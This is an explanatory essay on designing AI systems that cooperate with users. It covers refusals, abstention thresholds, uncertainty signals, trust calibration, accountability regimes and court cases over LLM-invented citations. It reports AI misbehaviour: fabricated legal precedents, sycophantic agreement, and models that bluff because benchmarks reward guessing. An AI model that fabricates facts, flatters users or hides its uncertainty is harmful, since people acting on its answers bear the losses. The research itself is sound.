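# Designing AI systems that cooperate with users: refusals, uncertainty signals and trust infrastructure

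## What does it mean for an AI system to cooperate with a person?

Human-AI cooperation is work that a person and an AI system do together towards one of the person's goals. Engineers studied it in cockpits, paper mills and ships long before computers could give advice in plain English. Much of the recent literature concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce answers in ordinary language. An LLM sometimes should not help, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case whoever acted on the answer bears the consequences. Designers have responded with proposals about when a system should decline, how it should signal uncertainty, what record it should leave and how a person can challenge what it did. The provider, the company that builds the system, is responsible for some of these measures, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it with customers, staff or citizens,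 is responsible for others.

An invented but ordinary case illustrates the situations these proposals address. A tenant uses an LLM-based assistant on her local council's website to work out her claim for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Her adult son has just moved back in, and she asks whether this changes her entitlement. The assistant gives the general rule but adds that the amount may depend on his earnings, which she has not entered. She then asks how the council treats irregular shifts like his. The council's documents do not cover this, so the assistant replies that it cannot tell her. When she asks it to fill in the form as if her son still lived elsewhere, it declines. The council's system stores her questions, the answers and the documents used to produce them. When she insists that one of the answers is wrong, the assistant passes the conversation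 to a benefits officer.

*Declining* means not doing what the user asked, for any reason. The assistant's response to the request about the form is a *refusal*, which means declining because the request is harmful, improper or against the rules. Its response about the shift pattern is an *abstention*, which means declining for lack of knowledge or evidence, though some studies call this refusal too. The remark about missing earnings is an *uncertainty signal*, any cue that an output may be wrong, such as a hedge, a percentage or a highlighted passage. *Traceability* means being able to find out afterwards what the system received, what it did and on what basis, and the stored conversation is meant to provide this. An *escalation path* is a defined route by which a doubt, error or dispute reaches a person with authority to act on it, here the benefits officer. *Contestability* is the practical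 ability of an affected person to challenge an output or decision and get it changed, so the tenant has it only if her objection can alter the result.

### Why a fluent answer feels like cooperation

*What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) reports that people's expectations of human collaboration also shape what they expect of AI. It draws on interviews with people who build collaborative AI systems and on work with users of a task assistant. People responded to computers in similar ways before language models existed. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, cites research in which computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while those that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones.

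LLMs supply many more cues of this kind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, which influence how competent and trustworthy a system seems, and to citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, which make it sound like an expert. Many models also tend to agree with users (sycophancy), which confirms what they already believe. Hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, are written as fluently as true ones, and readers take a sentence without a hedge as a confident one. This is partly a result of training, because the people who rate answers for developers often prefer the confident-sounding answer whether or not it is correct. If the assistant gives the tenant the wrong rule about her son, she may not be able to tell from its tone.

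Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, writes that LLM users experience an "illusion of cooperation". The model seems responsive and agreeable, but the conditions that sustain cooperation among people are missing. Codreanu takes those conditions from evolutionary theory and from Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources: repeated dealings, credible signals, shared norms, and ways to monitor one another and correct errors. An LLM has no stake in the outcome and answers to nobody. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers had to answer for submitting a brief with six precedents that an LLM had made up, but no bar association can discipline the LLM.

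Some evidence suggests that people sense the difference when they know their partner is a machine. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they were told it would go to an automatic controller, and in the other to a second operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both. Participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed person depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. This did not affect their willingness to delegate to the controller, which depended more on how much they trusted it. One explanation is that operators see responsibility as shared when they work with a person and as their own when they work with a machine. The experiment dates from 2000, long before LLMs, and people may forget the difference more easily when a system converses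 like a colleague.

The ability to repair misunderstandings is also missing. Two people who misunderstand each other can usually work out where it happened and correct it. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) argues that collaboration fails when the parties cannot establish shared assumptions, read the state of the task or mend misunderstandings efficiently, and that current LLM interfaces often support all of this poorly. Suppose the tenant writes that her son is "back", meaning for a fortnight, and the assistant assumes he has moved in permanently. A benefits officer would probably ask how long he was staying, but the assistant may go on to give several answers that look correct and rest on the wrong assumption.

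Researchers disagree about how much "cooperation" should require. The survey *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025) uses the word for the lesser relation and reserves "collaboration" for two-way communication with joint decisions, which current methods do not deliver. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat* (2025) describes LLMs as "followers, not partners" by design. Codreanu asks more of cooperation itself and proposes that the organisations around the model supply the missing parts, without suggesting that engineers could give a model a sense of responsibility. Designers would then treat the user, AI and institution as one unit. Codreanu's framework starts from that unit and weighs the benefit of consulting a system against the losses it leaves with people. *Trust infrastructure* refers to the records, escalation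 paths, incident procedures and sanctions that make a system's promises checkable.

Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. They also observe that a machine without intentions of its own still embodies those of its designers. Much of the tenant's trust in the assistant is therefore trust in the council that chose it and the company that built it.

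### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what she then does with the output, whether she accepts, checks or ignores it. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, while the tenant may use the assistant despite distrusting it because the council's phone line has closed for the day.

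A questionnaire in which users say they trust a product is weak evidence about what they do with its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (a correlation of 0.425). *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

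*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how dependable the system is at the task. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The resolution and specificity of trust also matter. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes her trust. *Specificity* is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The tenant should trust the assistant about which documents to bring, but be warier about her son's irregular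 wages, and warier still in the week after the rules change.

Behaviour can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table is simple to apply, and ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used this scheme. But it leaves out what the person thought before the advice arrived. If the tenant already believed, correctly, that her son's return affects the claim, and the assistant agrees, her case goes in the top left cell even though she didn't rely on the advice. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right nine times in ten will also be right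 nine times in ten, without having shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

Ten of the other experiments use a stricter method. Participants make a decision, see the system's advice, and then decide again. In cases where the participant and the system initially disagreed, the researchers check whether participants who were wrong switch to correct advice and whether those who were right reject incorrect advice. Success at both is much better evidence of discernment than high final accuracy.

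Even this fits LLMs badly. An experiment needs an answer that a participant can accept or reject, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM's output is often partly right, that users adopt only some of it, and that its influence builds up over many turns of conversation. The tenant might accept the general rule, doubt the figure, and still frame her whole claim around the assistant's first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that the known harms from overreliance on LLMs are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of suitable measures. They also reject the idea that better models will solve the problem, since rarer errors in more convincing prose are harder to catch.

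### Where the design principles come from

In the late 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about whether to build software agents that act on a user's behalf or better tools for users to operate themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed twelve principles for combining the two, so that either the person or the program could take the initiative. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or drafted the appointment. Horvitz derived the thresholds between these options from the benefits and drawbacks of each.

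Several of the twelve principles anticipate the current debate. Software should account for its uncertainty about what the user wants, ask when the answer matters enough to justify the interruption, and limit the harm from wrong guesses. It should also do less when it has less information. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The assistant that gives a general rule but withholds a figure follows much the same advice.

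Twenty years after Horvitz's paper, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and research at Microsoft and elsewhere, and reduced them to 18. The guidelines cover what to do at the outset, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. They advise designers to make clear what the system can do and how often it may err, make correction easy, limit what the system does when it is uncertain, and let users find out why it acted as it did. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. An early draft also told designers to fall back to a human where appropriate, but the team found few examples of this in the products it inspected and merged the advice into the guideline on limiting what the system does.

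Both lists mainly cover one person using one product. Neither includes a record that outsiders can inspect or a body that can overturn a result. Codreanu puts these first, proposing uneditable logs, escalation paths, incident procedures, graduated sanctions and routes for contesting outputs. Some critics go further, arguing that technical fixes for overreliance are futile because its causes are institutional. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that regulators cannot act on overreliance that nobody can measure, and that teaching users caution achieves little if the product encourages the opposite. The council's case supports this reply, because a benefits officer can correct only the errors that someone notices, and whether the tenant notices them depends partly on what the screen shows her.

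Most of this advice consists of *design heuristics*, rules of thumb that practitioners distil from experience, theory and examples and expect to help in most cases. For a tested finding, researchers measure and compare how two groups behave, one using a system with a feature and the other using it without. Researchers often evaluate heuristics without such a comparison. Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners apply the guidelines to 20 popular products and judge whether each guideline was relevant and clear. That is a serious check on whether designers can use the guidelines, but it doesn't show whether people make better decisions with products that follow them.

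Sensible design advice, such as having an AI system explain its outputs, can produce disappointing results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that they helped people tell wrong advice from right. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

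Experiments have limits too. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their knowledge or interests, and seven experiments simulated the AI. People with more at stake, such as a tenant who could lose rent money, may behave differently. Still, unlike a list of recommendations, an experiment can provide evidence against a principle. Codreanu describes the framework's principles as design heuristics that still need validation, and attaches a hypothesis to each. One predicts that users of a system that appropriately refuses harmful requests will develop better calibrated trust than users of a system that always complies.

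## When is relying on an AI system worth the risk?

Codreanu's design principles rest on an expected-value calculation. Relying on an AI system makes sense when the information it can be expected to provide is worth more than the trouble of using it plus the losses that people can expect to bear when it is wrong. Codreanu writes this as an inequality:

Expected net value = VOI(ω, g, π) − C(u, d) − L(a, ω; Λ) > 0

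VOI is the *value of information*, the expected gain from consulting the system, such as a better recommendation or an honest indication of its uncertainty. It depends on the task (ω), the governance conditions around the system (g) and the system's policy (π), meaning how it behaves, including when it declines. C measures the time, effort and disruption that the interaction imposes on a user u in a field d. L is the *residual liability*, the expected loss that remains with people after the system produces its output (a). Λ is the *accountability regime*, the rules that determine who answers for errors.

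Designers choose the system's policy, institutions choose the governance conditions and the accountability regime, and users choose what to do with the output. A tenant using her council's assistant, for example, can decide whether to follow an answer, but not whether the council keeps records or who pays if the answer is wrong.

In the inequality, governance raises the value of information, because people can verify what they are told, and lowers the residual liability, because monitoring and records help someone find and repair errors sooner. Codreanu uses g* for the minimum level of governance at which the inequality can come out positive. Above that level, and with a system whose confidence matches its accuracy, an institution may reasonably expect its staff to consult the system, which Codreanu calls a "duty to consider".

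The threshold is hard to use in practice. Codreanu defines g* by the sign of the inequality without proposing a unit for governance, and nobody can locate g* without first estimating the other terms. A single scale also hides differences between institutions, since a council with excellent logs but no appeals procedure might get the same score as one with an excellent appeals procedure but no logs. Codreanu also treats the interaction cost as independent of g, although the checks and delays that good governance requires take up users' time.

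Codreanu's central claim is that stable cooperation between people and AI is impossible without institutions that distribute the residual risk, which is why Codreanu adds the institution as a third party. The inequality alone does not support such a strong claim, because the sum can be positive without an institution if errors are rare enough or do little enough harm. The claim is more plausible for high-stakes uses, where Codreanu believes the sum is often negative today.

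### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the assistant's answers are worth £200 to the tenant, using it takes £20 worth of her time, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an error leaves her with £5,000 of benefit to repay. Her expected loss from errors is £250, so the expected net value is £200 − £20 − £250 = −£70, and she should not rely on it.

Now suppose she can take each answer to an independent adviser. This costs her another £30 and catches 80 per cent of the errors before they do harm. The chance of a costly error falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to £50, so her expected net gain becomes £200 − £20 − £30 − £50 = £100.

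Alternatively, the council could agree to bear half of any loss its assistant causes, and change nothing else. The tenant's expected loss falls to £125 and her sum rises to +£55. But the council now expects to lose £125, so the total is still −£70. The outcome may even be worse, because the tenant now has a reason to use a system she was previously better off avoiding.

| Arrangement | Tenant | Council | Total |
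|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant bears the loss, no check | −£70 | £0 | −£70 |
| Tenant bears the loss and pays for a check | +£100 | £0 | +£100 |
| Each bears half, no check | +£55 | −£125 | −£70 |
| Each bears half, council pays for a check | +£155 | −£55 | +£100 |

Shifting liability therefore helps only if it changes what the deployer does. In this example it might, because the check costs £30 and prevents £200 of expected loss. A council that bears half the loss would avoid £100 of expected loss by paying for the check, and the check would be worthwhile for the council at any share above 15 per cent. Codreanu wants to change Λ so that deploying organisations bear more of the loss, and proposes verification logs, audit trails and named people who are accountable. But a log reduces the total loss only if someone uses it to catch or correct errors.

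By the same arithmetic, the tenant has a reason to check the answer when she bears the whole loss, but that only helps if she is able to check it. The council's documents do not cover her son's irregular shifts, so she has little to check an answer against, while the council can ask its own benefits officers. A lawyer who receives a citation from an LLM is in a much better position than the tenant, since she can look the case up. A sensible Λ would vary from one use to another, depending on who is best placed to catch an error.

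Codreanu also names four roles, each of which affects the inequality in a different way:

- *Responsible cooperators* are people who verify outputs, remain accountable for decisions and keep repair mechanisms working. They lower the residual liability, as the tenant does when she sees the adviser.
- *Predictive cooperators* are AI systems that produce useful output without bearing responsibility. Better calibration and clearer refusal boundaries raise the value of their information, but leave the allocation of liability as it was.
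- *Over-attributors* are users who treat fluent output as more authoritative than its reliability justifies. They skip the check and turn +£100 into −£70.
- *Structural defectors* are organisations that deploy systems without audit trails or clear accountability and leave users with the risk. Codreanu calls this transfer "responsibility laundering".

### Who pays when an LLM invents a court case?

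Courts have produced the best public record of an accountability regime at work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Codreanu's main example, lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss a personal injury claim against an airline cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. They had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, records that the lawyers at first stood by the citations and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on two lawyers and their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. He also required letters to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

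Codreanu reads the case as a failure of the accountability regime, in which the lawyer experienced the exchange as cooperative but bore all of the downside, so the residual liability became "catastrophically large". This reading fits the record only in part. The firm shared the penalty, and Castel based it on the lawyers' failure as gatekeepers and their decision to "double down", as well as on the original error. The lawyers could also have quickly looked up the cases. With that check, relying on the LLM could well have been worth the risk, so *Mata* illustrates over-attribution better than it illustrates a task for which nobody should use an LLM.

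Under the English judgment in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them.

Court decisions that discuss AI-invented material, usually false citations, have become common. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in Charlotin's database. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Many of the decisions ended without a penalty. Of the American entries, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The database marks 116 of the lawyers' entries as having led to a professional sanction. Where those entries give a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest,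 from Oregon, is about $110,000, though the figures mix penalties with awards of legal fees.

Canadian courts have also been lenient. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate database held 284 decisions by 4 November 2026. The legal technology company Lexum found that 83 per cent of the decisions it examined involved people without a lawyer, and that 77 per cent of proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

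The consequences for lawyers have ranged from a finding against them to a ban. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rule requiring lawyers to vouch for their filings, but imposed no sanction. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that the court barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. Her submissions cited non-existent cases, fictitious paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument.

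People who never used the tool often bear some of the loss. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a New York case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which the court entered judgment against a client because its lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a lawyer's firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. The law firm in the English case *Cork v Smith* also agreed to pay the additional costs, as UK Human Rights Blog (2026) reports. Codreanu's residual liability covers losses to "human actors" in general, so it can obscure who bears them. A careless lawyer may benefit from using an LLM because his client, his firm and his opponent bear part of the loss. In each of these cases, the court dealt with the tool's users or those they worked for, not with the company that built it.

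The rising count could be a sign that penalties for users do not deter them, which would support Codreanu's case for changing Λ, but it could also result from growing use of AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The number of invented citations could therefore rise even as each filing became less likely to contain one. The count cannot be turned into an error rate because, as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

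Some court orders also change how lawyers work. Vaquill reports that in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before the court for six months and placed their firm under a certification requirement for two years. The certification requirement resembles the check in the invented example because it affects the firm's next filing as well as penalizing the last one.

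Checking a draft for errors can still fail if nobody checks the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

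### Six principles and three documents

Codreanu proposes six principles for changing the governance conditions, the system's policy and the accountability regime until the inequality holds. The table lists each principle with its hypothesis, which Codreanu has not tested.

| Principle | What it requires | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity without symmetry | A contract stating what the system owes the user, and what the user and deployer owe in return | More appropriate reliance and less automation bias |
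| Institutions make trust real | Uneditable logs, escalation paths, incident procedures, graduated sanctions | More user confidence and less risk for the organisation |
| Conditional cooperation as the default | Modes for helping, refusing and withholding assistance, depending on authority, consent, data quality and oversight | Better calibrated trust |
| Defection as damage to the cooperation environment | Delays or extra checks for risky actions, human approval for irreversible ones, transparency to regulators and affected people | Fewer catastrophic errors |
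| Narrative and meaning as cooperation technology | Training users to recognise unearned displays of expertise ("authority theatre"), honest statements of limits, routes for challenging outputs | More frequent and more appropriate checking |
| Earth-first | Energy and resource accounting, and limits on deployments that damage the environment | More efficient AI applications |

Refusals belong mainly to the third principle, uncertainty signals to the fifth, and records to the second. The first principle combines all three in the *reciprocity contract*. The system must provide signals of uncertainty, clear boundaries for refusal, and traceability, while the user or deployer must provide oversight, a lawful purpose and safe working procedures. The council would have to ensure that the assistant mentions the missing earnings, declines to put false details on the form and records its sources.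 The tenant would have to use it honestly, and the council would have to keep enough benefits officers to deal with disputes.

The fourth principle is less directly relevant here. If the assistant could submit claims as well as answer questions, the principle might require a benefits officer to approve any submission that the tenant could not reverse. The sixth principle has little to do with refusals or uncertainty, and it fits the inequality badly because Codreanu's terms cover a consultation and the resulting liability, while environmental damage affects people elsewhere and in later years.

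The *Human-AI Cooperation Charter*, one of three documents that turn the principles into procedures, lists the system and its version, its intended uses, the reciprocity contract, and a person responsible for incidents. Under its template, the system must signal uncertainty below a confidence threshold, refuse certain tasks, and provide a trace of where each output came from. Each organisation fills in the threshold and the task list itself, so the hardest design decisions are still to be made. Users must verify every factual claim, report errors, and obtain expert review before using an output for a final decision. The tenant would therefore have to do much of the work she came to the assistant to avoid. Users would also remain responsible for checking, the same arrangement enforced in *Mata*.

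The *Defection Risk Register* lists predictable failures and gives each a likelihood, an impact and an owner. It rates automation bias, which here means accepting a wrong recommendation without checking it, "high" for both likelihood and impact, and the training lead must introduce mandatory checks. Another entry covers teams whose members copy one another's uncritical acceptance of AI output. The owner of the entry on responsibility laundering is the organisation's legal or compliance department. That department may know the risks best, but it works for the organisation that would benefit from shifting the blame.

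The *Cooperation Readiness Audit* is a set of questions for deciding whether an organisation should deploy the system at all. They cover the reciprocity contract, an easy way to report and repair errors, logs and escalation paths, user training, environmental effects, and whether someone has the authority to stop the deployment. An organisation can answer yes to most of these while its system gives bad advice. The excerpt Codreanu provides contains no question about how often the system is wrong or how much harm its errors cause, although the inequality depends on both.

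### Can rules for sharing a commons work with a machine?

Codreanu bases much of the framework on two bodies of work on cooperation. The first is Ostrom's research on shared resources, or commons, such as pastures and fisheries. From her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Codreanu takes the finding that stable cooperation needs clear rules, transparency, graduated sanctions and ways to correct errors. The second is political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, in which the same players meet many times, so a player who cheats can expect retaliation later. Codreanu cites Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 paper *The Evolution of Cooperation* for the idea that the parties need reliable mutual benefit over time, even if their abilities differ.

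Both accounts depend on parties who have something to lose. A herder who puts too many cattle on a shared pasture may face a fine from the neighbours or lose access to the grass. Codreanu describes an LLM that hallucinates as having defected without facing consequences, but defection in a repeated game is a choice between payoffs. An LLM has no payoff at stake, so the threat of a fine would not make it more careful. A provider may well reduce errors by retraining or withdrawing a faulty model, but this repairs the system without any bargain with the model.

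One reply is that the real parties are the provider, the deployer and the user, who all have stakes and use the model as a tool. Codreanu's own proposals fit this view, since they aim to change the rules for organisations. On this view, the council can refuse to renew the provider's contract after repeated failures, so the provider has a reason to prevent them. Graduated sanctions also make sense, and courts already use something like them when they warn one lawyer, fine another and suspend a third.

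The reply works better for some pairs than for others. A law firm can switch to another research tool, but the tenant cannot take her housing benefit claim to another council. If she withdrew cooperation, she would lose the rent money, with little effect on the council. She needs someone outside the relationship who can make the council answer for an error. It is not entirely clear who that would be in Codreanu's three-party structure of user, AI and institution. In parts of the paper, the institution is the organisation that deploys the system, and that organisation is also the most likely structural defector. If the same institution sets the rules and profits from breaking them, a court or regulator needs to have authority over it.

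Codreanu acknowledges some of these gaps. The paper assumes that institutions are rational and able to build the necessary infrastructure, which many are not, and it does not fully address the difference in power between AI developers and the communities they affect. Small organisations may be unable to afford monitoring. Codreanu leaves the question of how to enforce the principles to future work and calls for controlled studies of real deployments.

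The paper also doesn't estimate any of the quantities in its inequality. The error rate is probably the easiest to measure. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent even when they retrieved documents before answering. Using 17 per cent in the invented example would give −£670 without a check, but only if every hallucination led to a £5,000 loss. Some will be harmless, and users will notice others in time. Court records show the size of some losses, but only where somebody caught the error. To estimate the sum for the council's assistant, researchers would have to follow a sample of claims from the first question to the final payment and record how often tenants acted on wrong answers and what each mistake cost.

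## When should a system answer, ask or decline?

An average over many claims would show whether the council's assistant is worth having, but its chance of being right varies from one question to the next. It may be almost certain to be right about which documents the tenant should bring, and little better than guessing about her son's shifts. For each question, it can answer, ask her for more information, or decline.

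### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining, which scores 0, only when this expected score is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The system should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds t.

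When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A system with a 70 per cent chance of being right should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the system should answer. The table gives the expected score for answering at four values of t.

| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 70% chance of being right | 80% chance | 90% chance |
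|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing, given how harmful errors and rejections are. Horvitz applied similar reasoning to LookOut, his email assistant. He compared four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to, and calculated how likely the user must be to want action before acting is better than doing nothing. If an unwanted appointment harms the user three times as much as a wanted one helps her, LookOut should act only when that probability is above 75 per cent. If the program can also ask the user, there are two thresholds, and it asks when the probability falls between them.

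In a real deployment, t should depend on the consequences of right and wrong answers. If we use the figures from the housing benefit example, with £200 as the gain from a right answer and £5,000 as the loss from a wrong one, the loss is 25 times the gain. That makes t 25/26, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 96 per cent sure. If the tenant asks when the office opens, a mistake costs her a bus fare, so the threshold can be much lower. Codreanu's charter template has a space for only one confidence threshold, but using the same threshold for every question would be too strict for opening hours or too lax for benefit claims.

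### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests that developers use to compare models effectively set t at 0. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring encourages models to bluff. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

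The preprint proposes that tests state t and the penalty in their instructions, as some school exams do. (It gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies too much between applications for a general test to capture. A council knows what its assistant is for and could make a reasonable estimate of the harm.

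The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't show how many of today's hallucinations result from it. It explains why a developer who wants an honest model may have to accept a lower ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable. A model can still avoid hallucinating on those questions by abstaining.

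### Asking before answering

Abstaining misses a chance to help if the user could easily supply the missing information. Suppose the assistant has a 70 per cent chance of being right about the tenant's entitlement, and asking what her son earns would raise it to 90 per cent. Asking loses 0.1 points because it takes up her time. With t at 0.75, asking and then answering gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Answering at once gives −0.2 and abstaining gives 0, so the assistant should ask. With the other numbers unchanged, answering at once would be better only if the assistant's initial chance of being right were above 87.5 per cent.

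Whether the assistant should ask a question depends on whether the user can answer it. The tenant can find out what her son earns, but she cannot tell the assistant how the council treats irregular shifts, so on that point the assistant should abstain or refer her to a benefits officer.

Language models ask much less often than this reasoning suggests. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference removed. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0 per cent were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent of the answers to the complete questions. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context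 or stated what the model had assumed.

The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking, and some of the shortened questions still gave strong clues. The scoring also had the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. The two human raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to reclassify 247 replies as abstentions.

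More capable models show the same pattern. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent, with GPT-5.5 in between. When the researchers separately asked the models how likely each piece was to be the right one, the models' uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer. The error rate also rose, from 0 for the most detailed instructions to 77 per cent for the vaguest. The models could therefore report uncertainty that they did not act on.

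Better use of that signal would prevent only some of the errors. When the set contained pieces easily confused with the right one, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A model that asked whenever it reported being unsure would still have picked many of the lookalikes without asking.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

The threshold rule assumes that a system has an estimate of its chance of being right and that this estimate determines whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers each, and it got 63.7 per cent right. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. This time GPT-4o answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4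 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6 per cent. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

On a test that scored only accuracy, this would be a fall from 63.7 to 30.0 per cent. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's average score would improve from −0.45 to −0.10, but never answering would have scored 0. Of the questions it answered, it got 69.1 per cent right, below the 75 per cent needed to break even with this penalty. One reason is that it moved gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, so it still answered many questions on which its confidence was below 77 per cent.

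To test whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activity on confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions at the strongest setting for low confidence and 7.0 per cent at the strongest setting for high confidence. This is good evidence that the models' confidence helps determine whether they answer.

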